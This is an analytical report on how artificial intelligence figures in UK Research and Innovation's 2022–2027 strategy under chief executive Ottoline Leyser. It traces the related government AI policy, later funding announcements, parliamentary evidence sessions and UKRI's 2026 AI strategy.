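# Ottoline Leyser and the place of AI in UKRI's 2022–2027 strategy

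## UKRI, Ottoline Leyser and how the 2022 strategy is built

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the UK's largest public funder of research and innovation. It funds work in every discipline, in universities, research institutes and businesses. The plant biologist Ottoline Leyser was its chief executive from 2020 to 2025. In its first five-year strategy, *Transforming tomorrow together*, UKRI (2022) named artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology in which the UK should seek an advantage, but did not make it one of the five themes on which all of UKRI would work together. This raises the question of how much AI mattered to UKRI in those years.

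### Nine councils

Parliament created UKRI through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and it opened in 2018. It has nine councils, each run by an executive chair. Seven are research councils, each covering a different area: arts and humanities, biology and biotechnology, economic and social research, engineering and physical sciences, medicine, the natural environment, and, at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, large scientific facilities. The other two are Research England, which funds universities in England, and Innovate UK, which supports businesses that are developing new products and services.

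According to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), UKRI had a budget of £9.6 billion in 2023–24 and decided on 28,866 grant applications that year. The average competitive grant in 2022–23 was half a million pounds. Excluding block grants to English universities, 43% of UKRI's research and innovation spending in 2022–23 went to basic research, which is driven by curiosity. Applied research and experimental development, such as a company's pilot of a new process, each received 28%. Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025) reported a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026–27.

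Leyser told MPs in June 2025 that UKRI handled about 45% of public investment in research and development, and other government departments the remaining 55% (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Professor Dame Ottoline Leyser valedictory*, 2025). About £2 billion of the departments' money also passed through UKRI over the spending period then ending. UKRI had about 8,000 staff, more than half of whom worked in national facilities such as the British Antarctic Survey and had no role in awarding grants.

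### Block grants, project grants and who decides

University research receives public money by two routes, an arrangement called dual support. The first is a block grant to each university, which decides how to spend it. Research England calculates the grant by a formula based on the volume and quality of the university's research. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own bodies for this. The second route is a project grant, which pays for a specific piece of research. Researchers apply, outside experts review and rank the applications, and a council funds the best.

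In October 2025, Leyser explained to the House of Lords Science and Technology Select Committee how block grants and project grants fit together (*Valedictory session with former CEO of UK Research and Innovation*, 2025). UKRI distributes about a quarter of its budget as block grants. Project grants cover 80% of a project's full cost, and in England the block grant adds 64p for every pound of project money. By her arithmetic, 20p of that covers the shortfall and the university can invest the other 44p, for instance in work for charities, which pay a much smaller share of the cost. In practice, applicants ask for less than the rules allow, so project grants cover closer to 70%.

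Councils sometimes award competitive funding through calls on a topic they have chosen. In responsive mode, researchers propose projects on any topic they like. Leyser was particularly pleased with a responsive-mode scheme that spans the research councils, for projects that do not fit into any one of them.

Ministers set UKRI's budget and decide, with its advice, how much each council gets, and the secretary of state approves its strategy. The Haldane principle, as worded in UKRI's *Our relationship with the government*, leaves the choice of projects to "independent evaluation by experts" rather than to ministers. Government priorities therefore affect researchers mainly through the size of budgets or the topics of funding calls.

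Any UKRI strategy will take effect slowly. Grants run for several years, so UKRI has committed most of its money before each financial year begins. The National Audit Office found that this limits what UKRI can spend on new programmes, and that UKRI instead adjusts the direction of existing ones and encourages applicants to propose ideas in line with government aims.

### Leyser's approach to running UKRI

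Leyser is Regius Professor of Botany at Cambridge and an expert on how plants make decisions. She joined UKRI on secondment during the 2020 lockdown and ran it from her kitchen for the first few months. When UKRI introduced her successor, it said she had announced in January 2024 that she would not seek a second term. She left at the end of June 2025. Ian Chapman, a physicist who had led the UK Atomic Energy Authority, took over on 20 August, according to UKRI's *Professor Sir Ian Chapman*.

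Leyser told the Lords Science and Technology Select Committee that when she arrived, many people inside and outside UKRI saw it as "a tenth thing on top of the nine councils", there to control them. She wanted to replace that idea with the view that UKRI was its nine councils, whose executive chairs should choose, case by case, whether to work alone, in twos and threes, or all together. Part of her reason was that the UK will never spend as much as the United States or China, so it has to gain from being small and close-knit. She thought "balkanisation" among researchers, businesses and government was one of the system's greatest weaknesses.

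This left open how UKRI, which did not want to command its parts, would deliver what ministers asked for. Leyser told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that UKRI builds a platform of skills, infrastructure and curiosity-driven research, with "docking stations" to which government priorities can attach. She saw little conflict between the platform and the priorities, because she thought the priorities could not be sustained without it.

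Leyser also distrusted single fixes. When the Lords asked her about careers, she replied, "I am a systems person so I do not like 'one thing'." In her account of how research careers go wrong, reviewers want to be fair, so they rely on evidence that looks objective, chiefly publications. Everyone then competes on the same few measures, the pressure rises, and people who have spent time in industry or policy struggle to return. Nobody intended this result, and a single new rule would probably not undo it.

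When pressed to name one thing, she chose more varied career paths, because people who move between universities, companies and government take their skills and contacts with them and so connect the system without instructions from the centre. UKRI had therefore replaced the standard academic CV, which lists papers and prizes, with a narrative CV in which applicants give evidence of a wider range of contributions. She conceded that the new format still needed monitoring to see whether it was working.

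Her other answer was data. Two years into her term UKRI still kept nine separate financial ledgers, and it got down to one only at the end of it. Ministers who want something tend to set up a separate pot of money for it, which Leyser considered wasteful because one pound can serve several purposes. Training in clean energy in the north-east of England, for example, helps with skills, climate and regional growth at once. To talk ministers out of separate pots, UKRI had to show where the general money was going, and it could do so only in part. The National Audit Office found that UKRI did not routinely track centrally which strategic areas the research councils planned to fund, and that data gaps obscured around 15% of grants. This was a serious weakness for a chief executive who hoped to rely on trust instead of control.

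### Four principles and six objectives

Leyser signed the foreword to the 2022 strategy together with Sir Andrew Mackenzie, UKRI's chair, and much of her outlook is recognisable in it. UKRI set out four "principles for change":

- **Diversity** of people, ideas, institutions and infrastructure. The complaint behind it is that funders judge excellence by criteria that are too narrow.
- **Connectivity**, which means the movement of people and ideas between disciplines, between universities and business, and between countries. UKRI argued that diversity pays off fully only when different kinds of knowledge meet, and it rejected the view that research leads to innovation along a one-way line.
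- **Resilience**, or the capacity to withstand shocks, keep to long-term goals and still change direction when an opportunity appears. Sound finances and less bureaucracy both come under this heading.
- **Engagement** with the rest of society, including a part for a wider range of people in designing research. Discoveries that ignore what people need, on this argument, are slower to come into use.

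The six objectives divide up the work, and each has two or three numbered priorities, sixteen in all.

| Objective | Numbered priorities |
|---|---|
| 1. People and careers | 1.1 attract talented people and teams; 1.2 develop the full range of skills; 1.3 improve research culture |
| 2. Places | 2.1 strengthen clusters and partnerships; 2.2 improve financial sustainability; 2.3 secure up-to-date infrastructure |
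| 3. Ideas | 3.1 invest in a varied portfolio of research and innovation; 3.2 remove barriers between disciplines |
| 4. Innovation | 4.1 boost private investment; 4.2 speed up commercialisation and the exchange of knowledge |
| 5. Impacts | 5.1 address major challenges, through five strategic themes; 5.2 harness new technologies, in seven families; 5.3 transform key economic sectors |
| 6. UKRI as an organisation | 6.1 help its staff to collaborate and thrive; 6.2 make UKRI efficient and agile; 6.3 lead through partnership |

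Leyser later described the first five objectives as the components of a good research system and the principles as changes needed across all of them. The strategy is easiest to read as a grid, with each principle applied to each of these objectives. For infrastructure, this means considering whether the country has the right variety, whether the people who need it can get access to it, whether its owners can afford to keep it running, and whether its users have a say in it.

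Each priority has a list of commitments headed "We will". Many of them start with verbs such as "champion", "strengthen", "foster" and "catalyse", and commitments worded this way are difficult to fail. The few with dates concern how UKRI runs itself, such as lower running costs by 2024–25 and a net-zero estate by 2040. UKRI did not rank the sixteen priorities or give any of them a future budget.

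### What UKRI left to later plans

The strategy left the detail to plans due later in 2022. An annual corporate plan would set out actions across UKRI and the indicators for judging its performance, and each of the nine councils would publish a strategic delivery plan with its longer-term ambitions and its actions for the current spending period. UKRI would spend the strategy's first year working out its approach to the strategic themes, and it warned that progress would depend on budgets it did not yet have. To find out what a phrase in the strategy led to, a reader has to check those plans and then the spending.

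The National Audit Office found that none of the six objectives was specific, measurable or time-bound, which made it hard to tell what UKRI was trying to achieve or whether it was succeeding. It attributed part of the problem to the government. It counted 105 policy papers, published by 13 departments between 2021 and 2024, that gave UKRI a role, and nobody in government had prioritised those demands.

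Leyser defended the strategy's generality as deliberate. She told the Lords Science and Technology Select Committee that a single infrastructure project can have a precise target, with a delivery date and a number of users. For infrastructure as a whole, she said, the best one can do is ask whether people think they have access to what they need, and some will always say no. Lord Stern, who had raised the auditors' criticism, agreed that a strategy at this level becomes trivial if it is too specific.

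Leyser gave the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a better argument against targets. UKRI's Challenge Fund had a target for the private money that companies put in at the start. The fund did well on that measure, but UKRI then noticed that small firms were dropping out because they could not find the cash up front, so it began to count investment over a longer period. This is good evidence that a crude target can do harm, but weaker evidence for having no targets, since UKRI found a better one. Leyser did track a "balanced scorecard" of measures such as citations and the share of grants with business partners, but a trend without a target doesn't show how much progress would be enough.

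### The strategy's successor and UKRI's new sponsor

The 2022 strategy did not last its full five years. UKRI has archived it with a notice that the *UK Research and Innovation Strategy 2026 to 2031* supersedes it. The new strategy came out on 13 July 2026, when the Health Research Authority welcomed it as published "today" in *Our response to the publication of UKRI's five-year strategy* (2026). UKRI replaced the 2022 strategy early because it had changed chief executive and had promised a revised strategy "to reflect the vision" of Chapman.

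In *One year of leading UKRI*, Chapman (2026) starts instead with a mission for the whole organisation, "to advance knowledge, improve lives and drive growth", and aligns spending with it. He promises to be selective and accepts that some researchers are feeling the effects. The nine councils remain, but each is reviewing how it operates, and in October 2026 UKRI announced a voluntary exit scheme for staff and plans to unify its professional services.

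UKRI's sponsor department has changed twice since 2022. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) held the role when the 2022 strategy appeared, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over in February 2023. On 20 July 2026, a week after UKRI published its new strategy, the role passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is the former business and trade department renamed, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The same reorganisation split DSIT's functions among several departments. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since put forward the preferred candidate to run Research England, according to UKRI's *Preferred candidate named for Research England Executive Chair*.

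## Where AI appears in the strategy, and where it does not

UKRI named AI five times in its 2022 strategy, always in a list with other things. The same five mentions appear in the web version and the PDF, where they are on three of the 52 numbered pages.

| Place in the strategy | PDF page | How UKRI described AI | Listed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcomes, in the foreword | 6 | One of several "game changing technologies" in which to secure an advantage for the UK | Quantum computing, engineering biology |
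| Opening of Objective 5 | 33 | An expanding global market | Life sciences, space, green energy, fintech, the creative industries |
| Opening of Objective 5 | 33 | The subject of a government strategy, the AI Strategy, that UKRI would help to deliver | The National Space Strategy, the Life Sciences Vision |
| Priority 5.2 | 35 | Part of a technology family, "AI, digital and advanced computing" | Six other families |
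| Priority 5.2 | 35 | A field for national programmes | Quantum, engineering biology |

The last entry is the most definite, with UKRI pledging to build on existing national programmes and set up new ones, in coordination with government departments, researchers and industry. Priority 5.2 has four more pledges, on regional hubs, skills, adoption by businesses and international partnerships. These concern new technologies in general, so all four presumably apply to AI.

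No sentence in the strategy is about AI alone, and UKRI did not define the term. The PDF's reference list includes government policy on quantum technology, space and life sciences, but not the AI Strategy.

Butler (2022), in the June blog post *UKRI strategy*, put AI and healthcare "centre-stage" because UKRI mentioned them more than most other fields. He counted AI "in its many guises", which could include robotics and data science. Health is still more prominent than AI, with two of the five strategic themes and a separate section on life sciences, while AI has neither a theme nor a section of its own. Butler also thought there was "nothing concrete" in the strategy and guessed that it was a signpost for the councils, which is a fair description of the passages on AI.

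### UKRI's 2021 review of AI

UKRI had said much more about AI than it put in the strategy. It reviewed the field in *Transforming our world with AI*, from February 2021, thirteen months before the strategy. There it called AI a general purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that spreads through the whole economy, as steam power and electricity did. It expected AI to realise that potential within 20 years.

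The review lists eleven areas for support. Four concern the research itself: new AI methods, responsible AI, AI that works in real conditions, and applications in fields such as health and agriculture. The other seven concern what researchers and companies need, including skilled people, data, computing power and a central organisation to bring the community together, building on the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to UKRI's online summary, this second group is needed because the UK ranked third in the world for AI research and innovation but only eleventh for its ability to turn them into practical results.

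UKRI also put its existing AI portfolio at more than £1 billion. The parts add up to £1,075 million, of which £410 million was in "key strategic investments using or supporting the development of AI" and £665 million was for research and innovation and for people and skills. The first category is broad, since a project can use AI without adding anything to the field. The total is therefore better evidence of how widely AI had spread through UKRI's work than of how much UKRI spent on AI as a subject.

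The strategy's reference list does not include the 2021 review. UKRI explained in the strategy that it was an overarching framework and that other publications gave its plans for specific areas, which accounts for some of the brevity on AI. UKRI published a separate AI strategy in February 2026 and described it as building on the 2021 review.

### Theme, technology family and key sector

Under Objective 5, on impacts, UKRI sorted its priorities into three categories:

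- A **strategic theme** is a large problem in society that the councils tackle together, with new funding for programmes that cross disciplines.
- A **technology family** is a group of related technologies. UKRI took its seven from the government's Innovation Strategy, which had picked them out as areas where the UK had a global advantage.
- A **key sector** is a part of the economy, such as aerospace or agriculture. UKRI works with industry to find where the market is failing and directs investment there.

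The categories overlap. A company developing an AI tool to detect drug-resistant bacteria, for example, would fall under the infections theme, the AI technology family and the life sciences sector.

The five strategic themes are:

- **Building a green future**, on reaching net zero and improving the environment.
- **Securing better health, ageing and wellbeing**, which includes mental health, health inequalities and living with several conditions at once.
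- **Tackling infections**, on diseases of people, animals and plants and on resistance to antimicrobial drugs.
- **Building a secure and resilient world**, on national security and on how society and the economy withstand shocks.
- **Creating opportunities, improving outcomes**, on the causes and effects of disparities between places.

AI is not among them, but falls under one of the seven technology families. The other six cover robotics and smart machines; advanced materials and manufacturing; engineering biology; genomics and bioinformatics; electronics, photonics and quantum technologies; and energy, environment and climate technologies.

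None of the five themes is a technology, and UKRI did not rank themes above technologies, so AI's absence from the list is not a demotion. Organising joint work around problems makes sense if AI is a general purpose technology, because it could then contribute to all five themes. UKRI similarly wrote that it builds broad capabilities in "platform technologies" for use in many sectors.

The category did affect what UKRI promised, though. For the themes, UKRI promised to spend the first year drawing up research agendas with policymakers, businesses and civil society, and to take account of public values when designing programmes. Priority 5.2 contains no equivalent pledge for technologies. The gap is surprising for AI, since public engagement was one of the eleven areas in the 2021 review.

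UKRI was less consistent about whether AI is also a sector. At the start of Objective 5, it described AI as an expanding market and the AI Strategy as a "key sector strategy". It made its pledges on sectors in Priority 5.3, where it named the creative industries, space and life sciences, and then quantum technologies, clean technologies and the bioeconomy as emerging markets. AI is in neither group, although UKRI mentioned "communication and information technologies" among the sectors it supports, and that category would cover many AI companies.

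The theme closest to AI is "building a secure and resilient world". UKRI said that this theme would enhance national security "across virtual and physical spaces" by improving awareness of threats, preparation, decision-making and response. A project on cyberattacks that use AI would fit easily, and so would one on the failure of an AI system that a hospital or a power grid depends on. But UKRI did not name AI or any other technology here, so a researcher would have to argue that the subject belonged. Work on making AI systems more reliable would fit better under Priority 5.2.

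### AI as an unnamed research tool

All five mentions treat AI as something for the UK to develop or sell. Scientists also use AI in other fields of research, for instance to find patterns in large datasets, and UKRI covered this use in more general terms. In Priority 3.1 it promised to support cutting-edge tools for researchers and innovators, in particular "digital, data-driven and computational approaches", which include machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

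Priority 2.3 covers the equipment behind such tools. UKRI listed supercomputers and data resources among the infrastructure that good research needs, and promised to develop and maintain it. Training AI models takes a lot of computing power and data, so this may have been as important to AI researchers as anything in Priority 5.2. UKRI did not say how much computing power it would provide or who could use it, though in the 2021 review it had set the aim that access to data and computing should not be a barrier to research.

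The general wording hid AI where it might have been expected. UKRI named genomics, bioinformatics and engineering biology, but not AI, as technologies that were "revolutionising the life sciences sector", even though its own review included health among the applications of AI.

UKRI promised to shorten the expert review of grant applications by automating processes and asking for less information. Nothing suggests that it meant AI would judge applications. It also set no rules for applicants or reviewers who use AI to write, which is unsurprising, as OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until eight months later. In its next strategy, UKRI (2026) wrote that AI "is redefining curiosity driven research" and promised to help researchers use it responsibly.

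### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

UKRI came closest to discussing the risks of AI in a case study at the end of Objective 5. The case study is about the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which studies machines and software that act or decide with little human control. UKRI's examples are driverless cars, surgical robots and decision-making algorithms.

The programme began as a submission to the Big Ideas scheme of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It then secured £33 million from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund, and the councils for the arts and humanities and for economic and social research joined. Experts from over 10 disciplines and more than 20 universities worked on technical questions, questions about how people and technology affect each other, and questions in the humanities. The aim was to design, develop and introduce autonomous systems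 in a way that earns people's trust.

The mix of disciplines is good evidence that UKRI did not regard trustworthy AI as a matter for engineers alone. However, UKRI wrote little about the risks. It began with the benefits, better services and products at lower cost, and named no harms, such as accidents or biased decisions. It presented trust mainly as something autonomous systems need before people will adopt them. The programme was already running, so the case study added no new commitment. The phrase "responsible AI", which recurs in the 2021 review, does not appear in the strategy.

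### Quantum as the model for a national programme

UKRI chose quantum technology as its example of a national technology programme. Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, sensing and communication. The National Quantum Technologies Programme coordinates several streams of funding, which support work from university research to commercial products.

UKRI reported that the quantum programme's research hubs had attracted £75 million in partnerships and investment. Start-ups had raised more than £135 million and employed over 370 people, and a fund for commercialising the technology had put over £125 million into industry-led projects. UKRI also said that the UK's quantum industry had the most venture capital investment in Europe.

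UKRI gave no comparable figures for AI in the strategy, even though it had counted an AI portfolio of over £1 billion the year before. One likely reason is that quantum was easier to present as a joined-up programme, because so much AI work takes place inside other disciplines and companies. Leyser still used quantum as her example in October 2025, when she told the Lords Science and Technology Select Committee that it had taken hard work, through a ten-year programme, to create a "fully joined-up system". The quantum example gives an idea of what UKRI meant by a national programme, but the strategy does not specify which existing AI programmes UKRI planned to build on, or what a new one would do.

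### Could anyone tell whether UKRI had succeeded?

The National Audit Office complained that UKRI's objectives were not specific, measurable or time-bound, and this applies fully to AI. The goal was "UK strategic advantage", but UKRI did not say over whom, by what measure or by when. The auditors found the same fault in the ten objectives the government set for UKRI in 2018, so the problem was older than Leyser's strategy. Wonkhe, a news and comment site on higher education, was not surprised, because it thought UKRI had become the "everything box" for a government's hopes, a description that fits the long lists in which AI appears.

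Leyser replied that precise targets suit single projects, not a whole strategy. This is reasonable for an aim such as "world-class impacts", but less so for AI. She told the Science and Technology Select Committee that the auditors' approach "works brilliantly at a slightly lower level of granularity", and the AI pledges are at that level because they concern one technology family, under one priority of one objective. Her example of a suitable short-term target was training so many thousand PhD students in a given area, and UKRI could have set such a target for AI in 2022. Her defence holds only if the councils' delivery plans supplied the targets the strategy left out.

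A target for results would have been harder to set. An obvious one was to improve the UK's eleventh place for putting AI research to use, but UKRI controls only some of what decides a national ranking. Leyser also pointed out to the committee that economic outcomes take a long time and depend on many organisations.

In 2024 UKRI developed an algorithm that sorts grants by subject from their titles and descriptions. According to the National Audit Office, UKRI uses it to track spending on the government's five priority technologies, including AI. The resulting figures would show whether AI's share was growing, but not whether the strategy was the cause. UKRI spent around £1 billion in 2023–24 on curiosity-driven grants whose subjects it does not try to influence through its strategy, so more AI research among these grants would reflect what applicants wanted to study.

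On a generous reading, UKRI kept its main pledge. Leyser told the Science and Technology Select Committee that UKRI had built joined-up programmes on critical technologies, and gave quantum and AI as examples. UKRI never said how it would judge whether those programmes brought the UK an advantage. It was preparing to publish new objectives when she spoke. She expected them to be broad and stable, with short-term targets beneath them that would change every year, which is roughly what the AI pledges of 2022 had lacked.

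## How the strategy's AI priority followed government policy and became spending

Ministers had settled most of UKRI's position on AI before UKRI published its strategy. They identified AI as a national strength in 2021 and from 2023 backed that choice with funding, much of which UKRI distributed.

### What the government asked for in 2021

The priority goes back to the UK Government's *UK Innovation Strategy* of July 2021, the source of UKRI's seven technology families. Ministers also promised "innovation missions" on major problems in the strategy. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, asked UKRI and Innovate UK to "operationalise" these plans, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s innovation strategy to specify ‘missions’ and ‘strategic tech’*.

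Ministers were much more specific in September, in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan. They thought that British AI research was world class but that its use in the wider economy was "behind where it could be". UKRI's main task was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme across all its councils, which would join up work that the government considered "siloed and discipline-focused". The programme had five aims:

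- to develop new AI technologies, including AI that uses less power and AI that people can trust
- to give researchers a route to money for high-risk ideas, with more for those that show promise
- to recruit and train AI leaders, data scientists and software engineers
- to build centres of AI activity around the country, with the Alan Turing Institute as their hub
- to support AI companies and help other businesses and the public sector to adopt AI.

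The government gave UKRI two more jobs to share with the Office for AI, the government's AI policy team at the time. One was a study, due within a year, of how much computing power the country needed for AI. The other was a programme to spread AI in sectors that had a lot to gain from it but did not yet use it much.

This fills a gap in UKRI's 2022 strategy, which promised national AI programmes without describing any.

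UKRI also left out the government's more cautious passages. Ministers had promised to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". They did not ask UKRI to work on this directly, although trustworthy AI was part of the research programme.

### Five critical technologies

In March 2023 the government published its Science and Technology Framework, one of the first products of the new DSIT. In a statement in Hansard, ministers called it "the strategic anchor" for policy and promised an action plan for each of its ten strands by that summer. The strands are critical technologies, signalling the UK's strengths, investment in research and development, skills, finance for innovative companies, procurement, international opportunities, infrastructure, regulation and standards,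 and innovation in the public sector.

DSIT's *Landscape Review Response* names quantum, AI, engineering biology, telecoms and semiconductors as the five critical technologies. AI was more prominent on this list than in 2021, when it shared one of seven technology families with "digital and advanced computing". It was now listed separately, while robotics, advanced materials, genomics and climate technologies were no longer included.

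Leyser told both parliamentary committees that she was a "huge fan" of the framework. She liked it because it set out everything a government has to get right for research to produce benefits, not because of its list of technologies. At the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she focused on procurement. She said that a public body that needs a quick way to test for cholesterol tends to order a particular device when it should ask companies to solve the problem. She thought the United States was far better at using public purchasing to bring research into use. She told the Lords committee that regulation and stable policy mattered too.

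One would expect this from someone who distrusts single fixes. The framework also suited UKRI because it made others responsible for procurement, regulation and much of the finance.

The government announced £370 million with the framework. But in *The Science and Technology Framework*, an analysis for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, Rathbone (2023) pointed out that the research budget had lost £1.6 billion a few weeks earlier. He also complained of too many short-term funding announcements.

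### The platform and its docking stations

Leyser used the image of a platform with docking stations for government priorities to explain how UKRI could follow a list of technologies and still leave researchers free. She said UKRI had won more freedom to move money between budget lines, so it could adjust when priorities changed while protecting the platform.

Leyser thought directed research depends on the platform for two reasons. Nobody can predict which ideas will matter, so a directed programme needs a stock of discoveries that other people made out of curiosity. Funding for the platform also pays to train PhD students, technicians and project managers, whom directed programmes and companies then employ. She told the Science and Technology Select Committee that directed and curiosity-driven research were "interdependent".

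The history of AI supports her first reason. As UKRI wrote in 2026, today's AI builds on decades of curiosity-driven research in mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and linguistics. A funder that had backed only "AI" over those decades would have missed much of that research.

Kit Malthouse, a sceptical Conservative MP, reminded Leyser of the "great technologies" chosen under David Willetts, a former science minister, and of Theresa May's industrial strategy, and asked whether science fits neatly into a planned economy. "Science totally does not," she replied, though she thought priorities had a place later, once there were discoveries to apply.

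Malthouse suggested that governments like to name the technologies they want to win in because the public understands that better than funding many things to see what works. Asked whether this might squeeze out the PhD student who happens to find a cure for blindness in rats, Leyser said it could not, "because then we will not have the fuel" for the government's priorities.

That reply shows that squeezing out curiosity-driven research would be foolish, but not that it can't happen, because two activities can depend on each other and still compete for the same money. The platform metaphor also doesn't show how much each should get. Malthouse also asked whether UKRI could bring in industries not on the government's list if a discovery justified it. Leyser answered "Absolutely" but gave no example.

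Leyser was more convincing on how to judge the two kinds of spending. Malthouse thought that if discovery is random, the main measure of success must be hope. Leyser agreed up to a point. She would judge the platform by how often other researchers cite the work, not by its financial return. She would judge a priority docked to the platform, such as growth outside London, by whether UKRI was achieving it. She accepted Malthouse's summary that UKRI's outputs are "directable but not controllable".

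In evidence to the Lords, Leyser said that Innovate UK's open grants for small companies had arguably become too unfocused, and that it might make more sense to concentrate the money on the sectors in the industrial strategy. UKRI had some influence over that list of sectors, because the government had used UKRI's data when choosing them.

### AI spending in 2023 and 2024

The first large sum was £250 million for "technology missions" in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology. AI received the biggest share, £110 million, and the other two £70 million each. UKRI's announcement, reproduced in the Henry Royce Institute's *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK’s world-leading position* (2023), gives four purposes for the AI money:

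- to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2% by 2030, with AI in sectors such as transport, energy and agriculture
- to increase the use of trusted AI in healthcare by 2030
- to raise productivity by 20% in sectors that use little AI, such as construction, through a parallel programme called BridgeAI
- to make AI responsible and trustworthy across all the missions.

The two percentages are more specific than anything UKRI wrote about AI in its 2022 strategy, which fits Leyser's view that targets should be set for programmes. They are still hard to check, because UKRI gave no baseline for either and £110 million could account for only a small part of any national fall in emissions.

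BridgeAI closely resembles the programme for low-adoption sectors that ministers had requested in 2021. UKRI put another £35 million into it from Innovate UK's core budget. The whole fund later grew to £320 million, when the government added telecoms.

Four more announcements followed within about a year.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | £110 million, out of £250 million | AI technology missions | Government fund, which UKRI managed |
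| Alongside the missions | £35 million | BridgeAI | UKRI, from Innovate UK's core budget |
| June 2023 | £54 million, including £31 million for Responsible AI UK | Research on trustworthy AI | Government priority; UKRI awarded the grants |
| October 2023 | £117 million | 12 centres for training PhD students in AI | Shared: a government commitment within UKRI's usual work |
| November 2023 | £300 million | The AI Research Resource, computing power for researchers | Government programme, which UKRI helped to deliver |
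| 2024 | £100 million | AI research | Government priority; UKRI awarded the grants |

Responsible AI UK, a research programme that spans many universities, matches the fourth purpose of the technology missions, so some of the June money probably came out of the £110 million. Adding these sums together would then count that money twice.

Only the £35 million looks like UKRI's own choice. In most other cases the government chose the subject and UKRI chose the projects, which is how the Haldane principle is supposed to work. The doctoral centres are a mixed case, because UKRI trains PhD students in every discipline but ministers had promised in the National AI Strategy to keep supporting AI centres. An earlier round had supported 16 centres, with up to £100 million for 1,000 PhDs.

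The largest sum went on computers. Ministers had worried in 2021 that the UK's computing infrastructure was behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and that university researchers could not match the computing power of large companies. A research council would have struggled to find £300 million for this without taking it from grants.

Leyser found it harder to say what such spending had produced. When Malthouse asked for a company that people would recognise, she mentioned an "autonomous vehicle unicorn", a start-up worth over a billion dollars, but did not name it. She then said that 80% of the start-ups and spin-outs UKRI supports are still active after five years, against 40% nationally. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of UKRI's effect, because UKRI picks companies that already look promising.

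### Who pays for the AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 a new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made many recommendations on computing, skills and adoption. That June, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Leyser whether the money for the plan was coming out of UKRI's budget.

Leyser said that after a spending review, DSIT received a budget, decided which tasks it wanted UKRI to carry out and gave it the money for them. Until then, UKRI had no budget from which to fund the plan. She expected UKRI to receive funds to deliver "a significant number of things" from the plan, though not all of them. UKRI's budget for 2026–27 was still unconfirmed ten months before the year began. Leyser hoped for an answer in the autumn, which would have been earlier than in some previous years.

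She described the procedure clearly, but Onwurah's question was really about whether AI would displace something else. If DSIT has a fixed total to divide, any money for the action plan leaves less for other research, whichever budget it appears in.

The Labour MP Allison Gardner asked Leyser what UKRI would do. Leyser said it would deliver many of the plan's measures on skills, such as fellowships, and fund basic research into AI whose workings people can understand. For some other recommendations, UKRI would only give advice.

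Gardner also asked about the government's new sovereign AI unit and what Leyser understood by "sovereign AI". Leyser said she would probably have to get back to Gardner, as the term was broad and she did not want to get it wrong. She thought much of the work was about keeping the UK at the front of a competitive field. Onwurah said that Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had not been able to answer fully either. Leyser's reply shows a practical limit of the docking stations, since UKRI would struggle to build one for an undefined priority.

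### UKRI's first AI strategy

After Leyser had left, the UK Government's *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs* set out a £38.6 billion settlement for UKRI, in which AI funding would "more than double to £1.6 billion". The £1.6 billion covers the four years from 2026 to 2030, an average of £400 million a year. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that money for curiosity-driven research would stay broadly flat. Most of the growth was going to priority areas.

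UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026. In this *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*, UKRI set six priority areas, with aims for 2031:

- **Technology development.** The UK should lead in five kinds of AI: explainable systems, systems that keep a person involved in decisions, agents that carry out tasks by themselves, AI that runs on local devices, and AI with a smaller environmental footprint.
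- **AI in research.** Researchers in all disciplines should have fair access to AI tools, data and computing.
- **Skills and talent.** UKRI wants more technical experts, and proper career paths for research software engineers, data scientists and ethics specialists.
- **Innovation and adoption.** AI companies should start, grow and stay in the UK, and the health service and other systems should be able to introduce AI faster and at lower cost.
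- **Responsible and trustworthy AI.** Regulated sectors should be using systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable.
- **Data and infrastructure.** UKRI will help to build the AI Research Resource and prepare datasets that protect privacy.

UKRI called AI its "biggest single investment area" for 2026 to 2030, with £1.6 billion, or about 4% of the settlement. AI is the largest only among UKRI's priority areas, narrowly ahead of life sciences, which gets £1.5 billion in UKRI's new five-year strategy. The strategy also gives £8.9 billion in block grants to English universities and £3.3 billion to research that applicants propose.

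Nor is all of it UKRI's to direct. The sum includes work that UKRI will do for DSIT, as National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* reported. Three of the investments that UKRI highlighted at the launch were not new either:

- up to £250 million for cloud computing
- up to £137 million for AI in science
- £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge.

The £137 million is also part of the £2 billion that the government is spending on the action plan, according to the UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy*, so adding up the announcements counts some money twice. The £1.6 billion, however, excludes AI work in UKRI's other programmes, for which UKRI gives no total.

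Even so, AI had its own budget and plan by 2026. In UKRI's 2022–2027 strategy it had neither, and was part of one technology family. Charlotte Deane, who also runs the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, was now in charge of it. In its 2026–2031 strategy, UKRI put AI first among its technologies and promised £750 million for digital and computing infrastructure, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

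UKRI is also changing how it organises AI. In its delivery plan for 2026–27, it promised to fund priorities such as AI through "single, integrated UKRI programmes" instead of several programmes across the councils. Ministers had requested something similar in 2021. Leyser had cited AI as an area where UKRI built joined-up programmes, but the work was evidently unfinished, since her successor promised it again.

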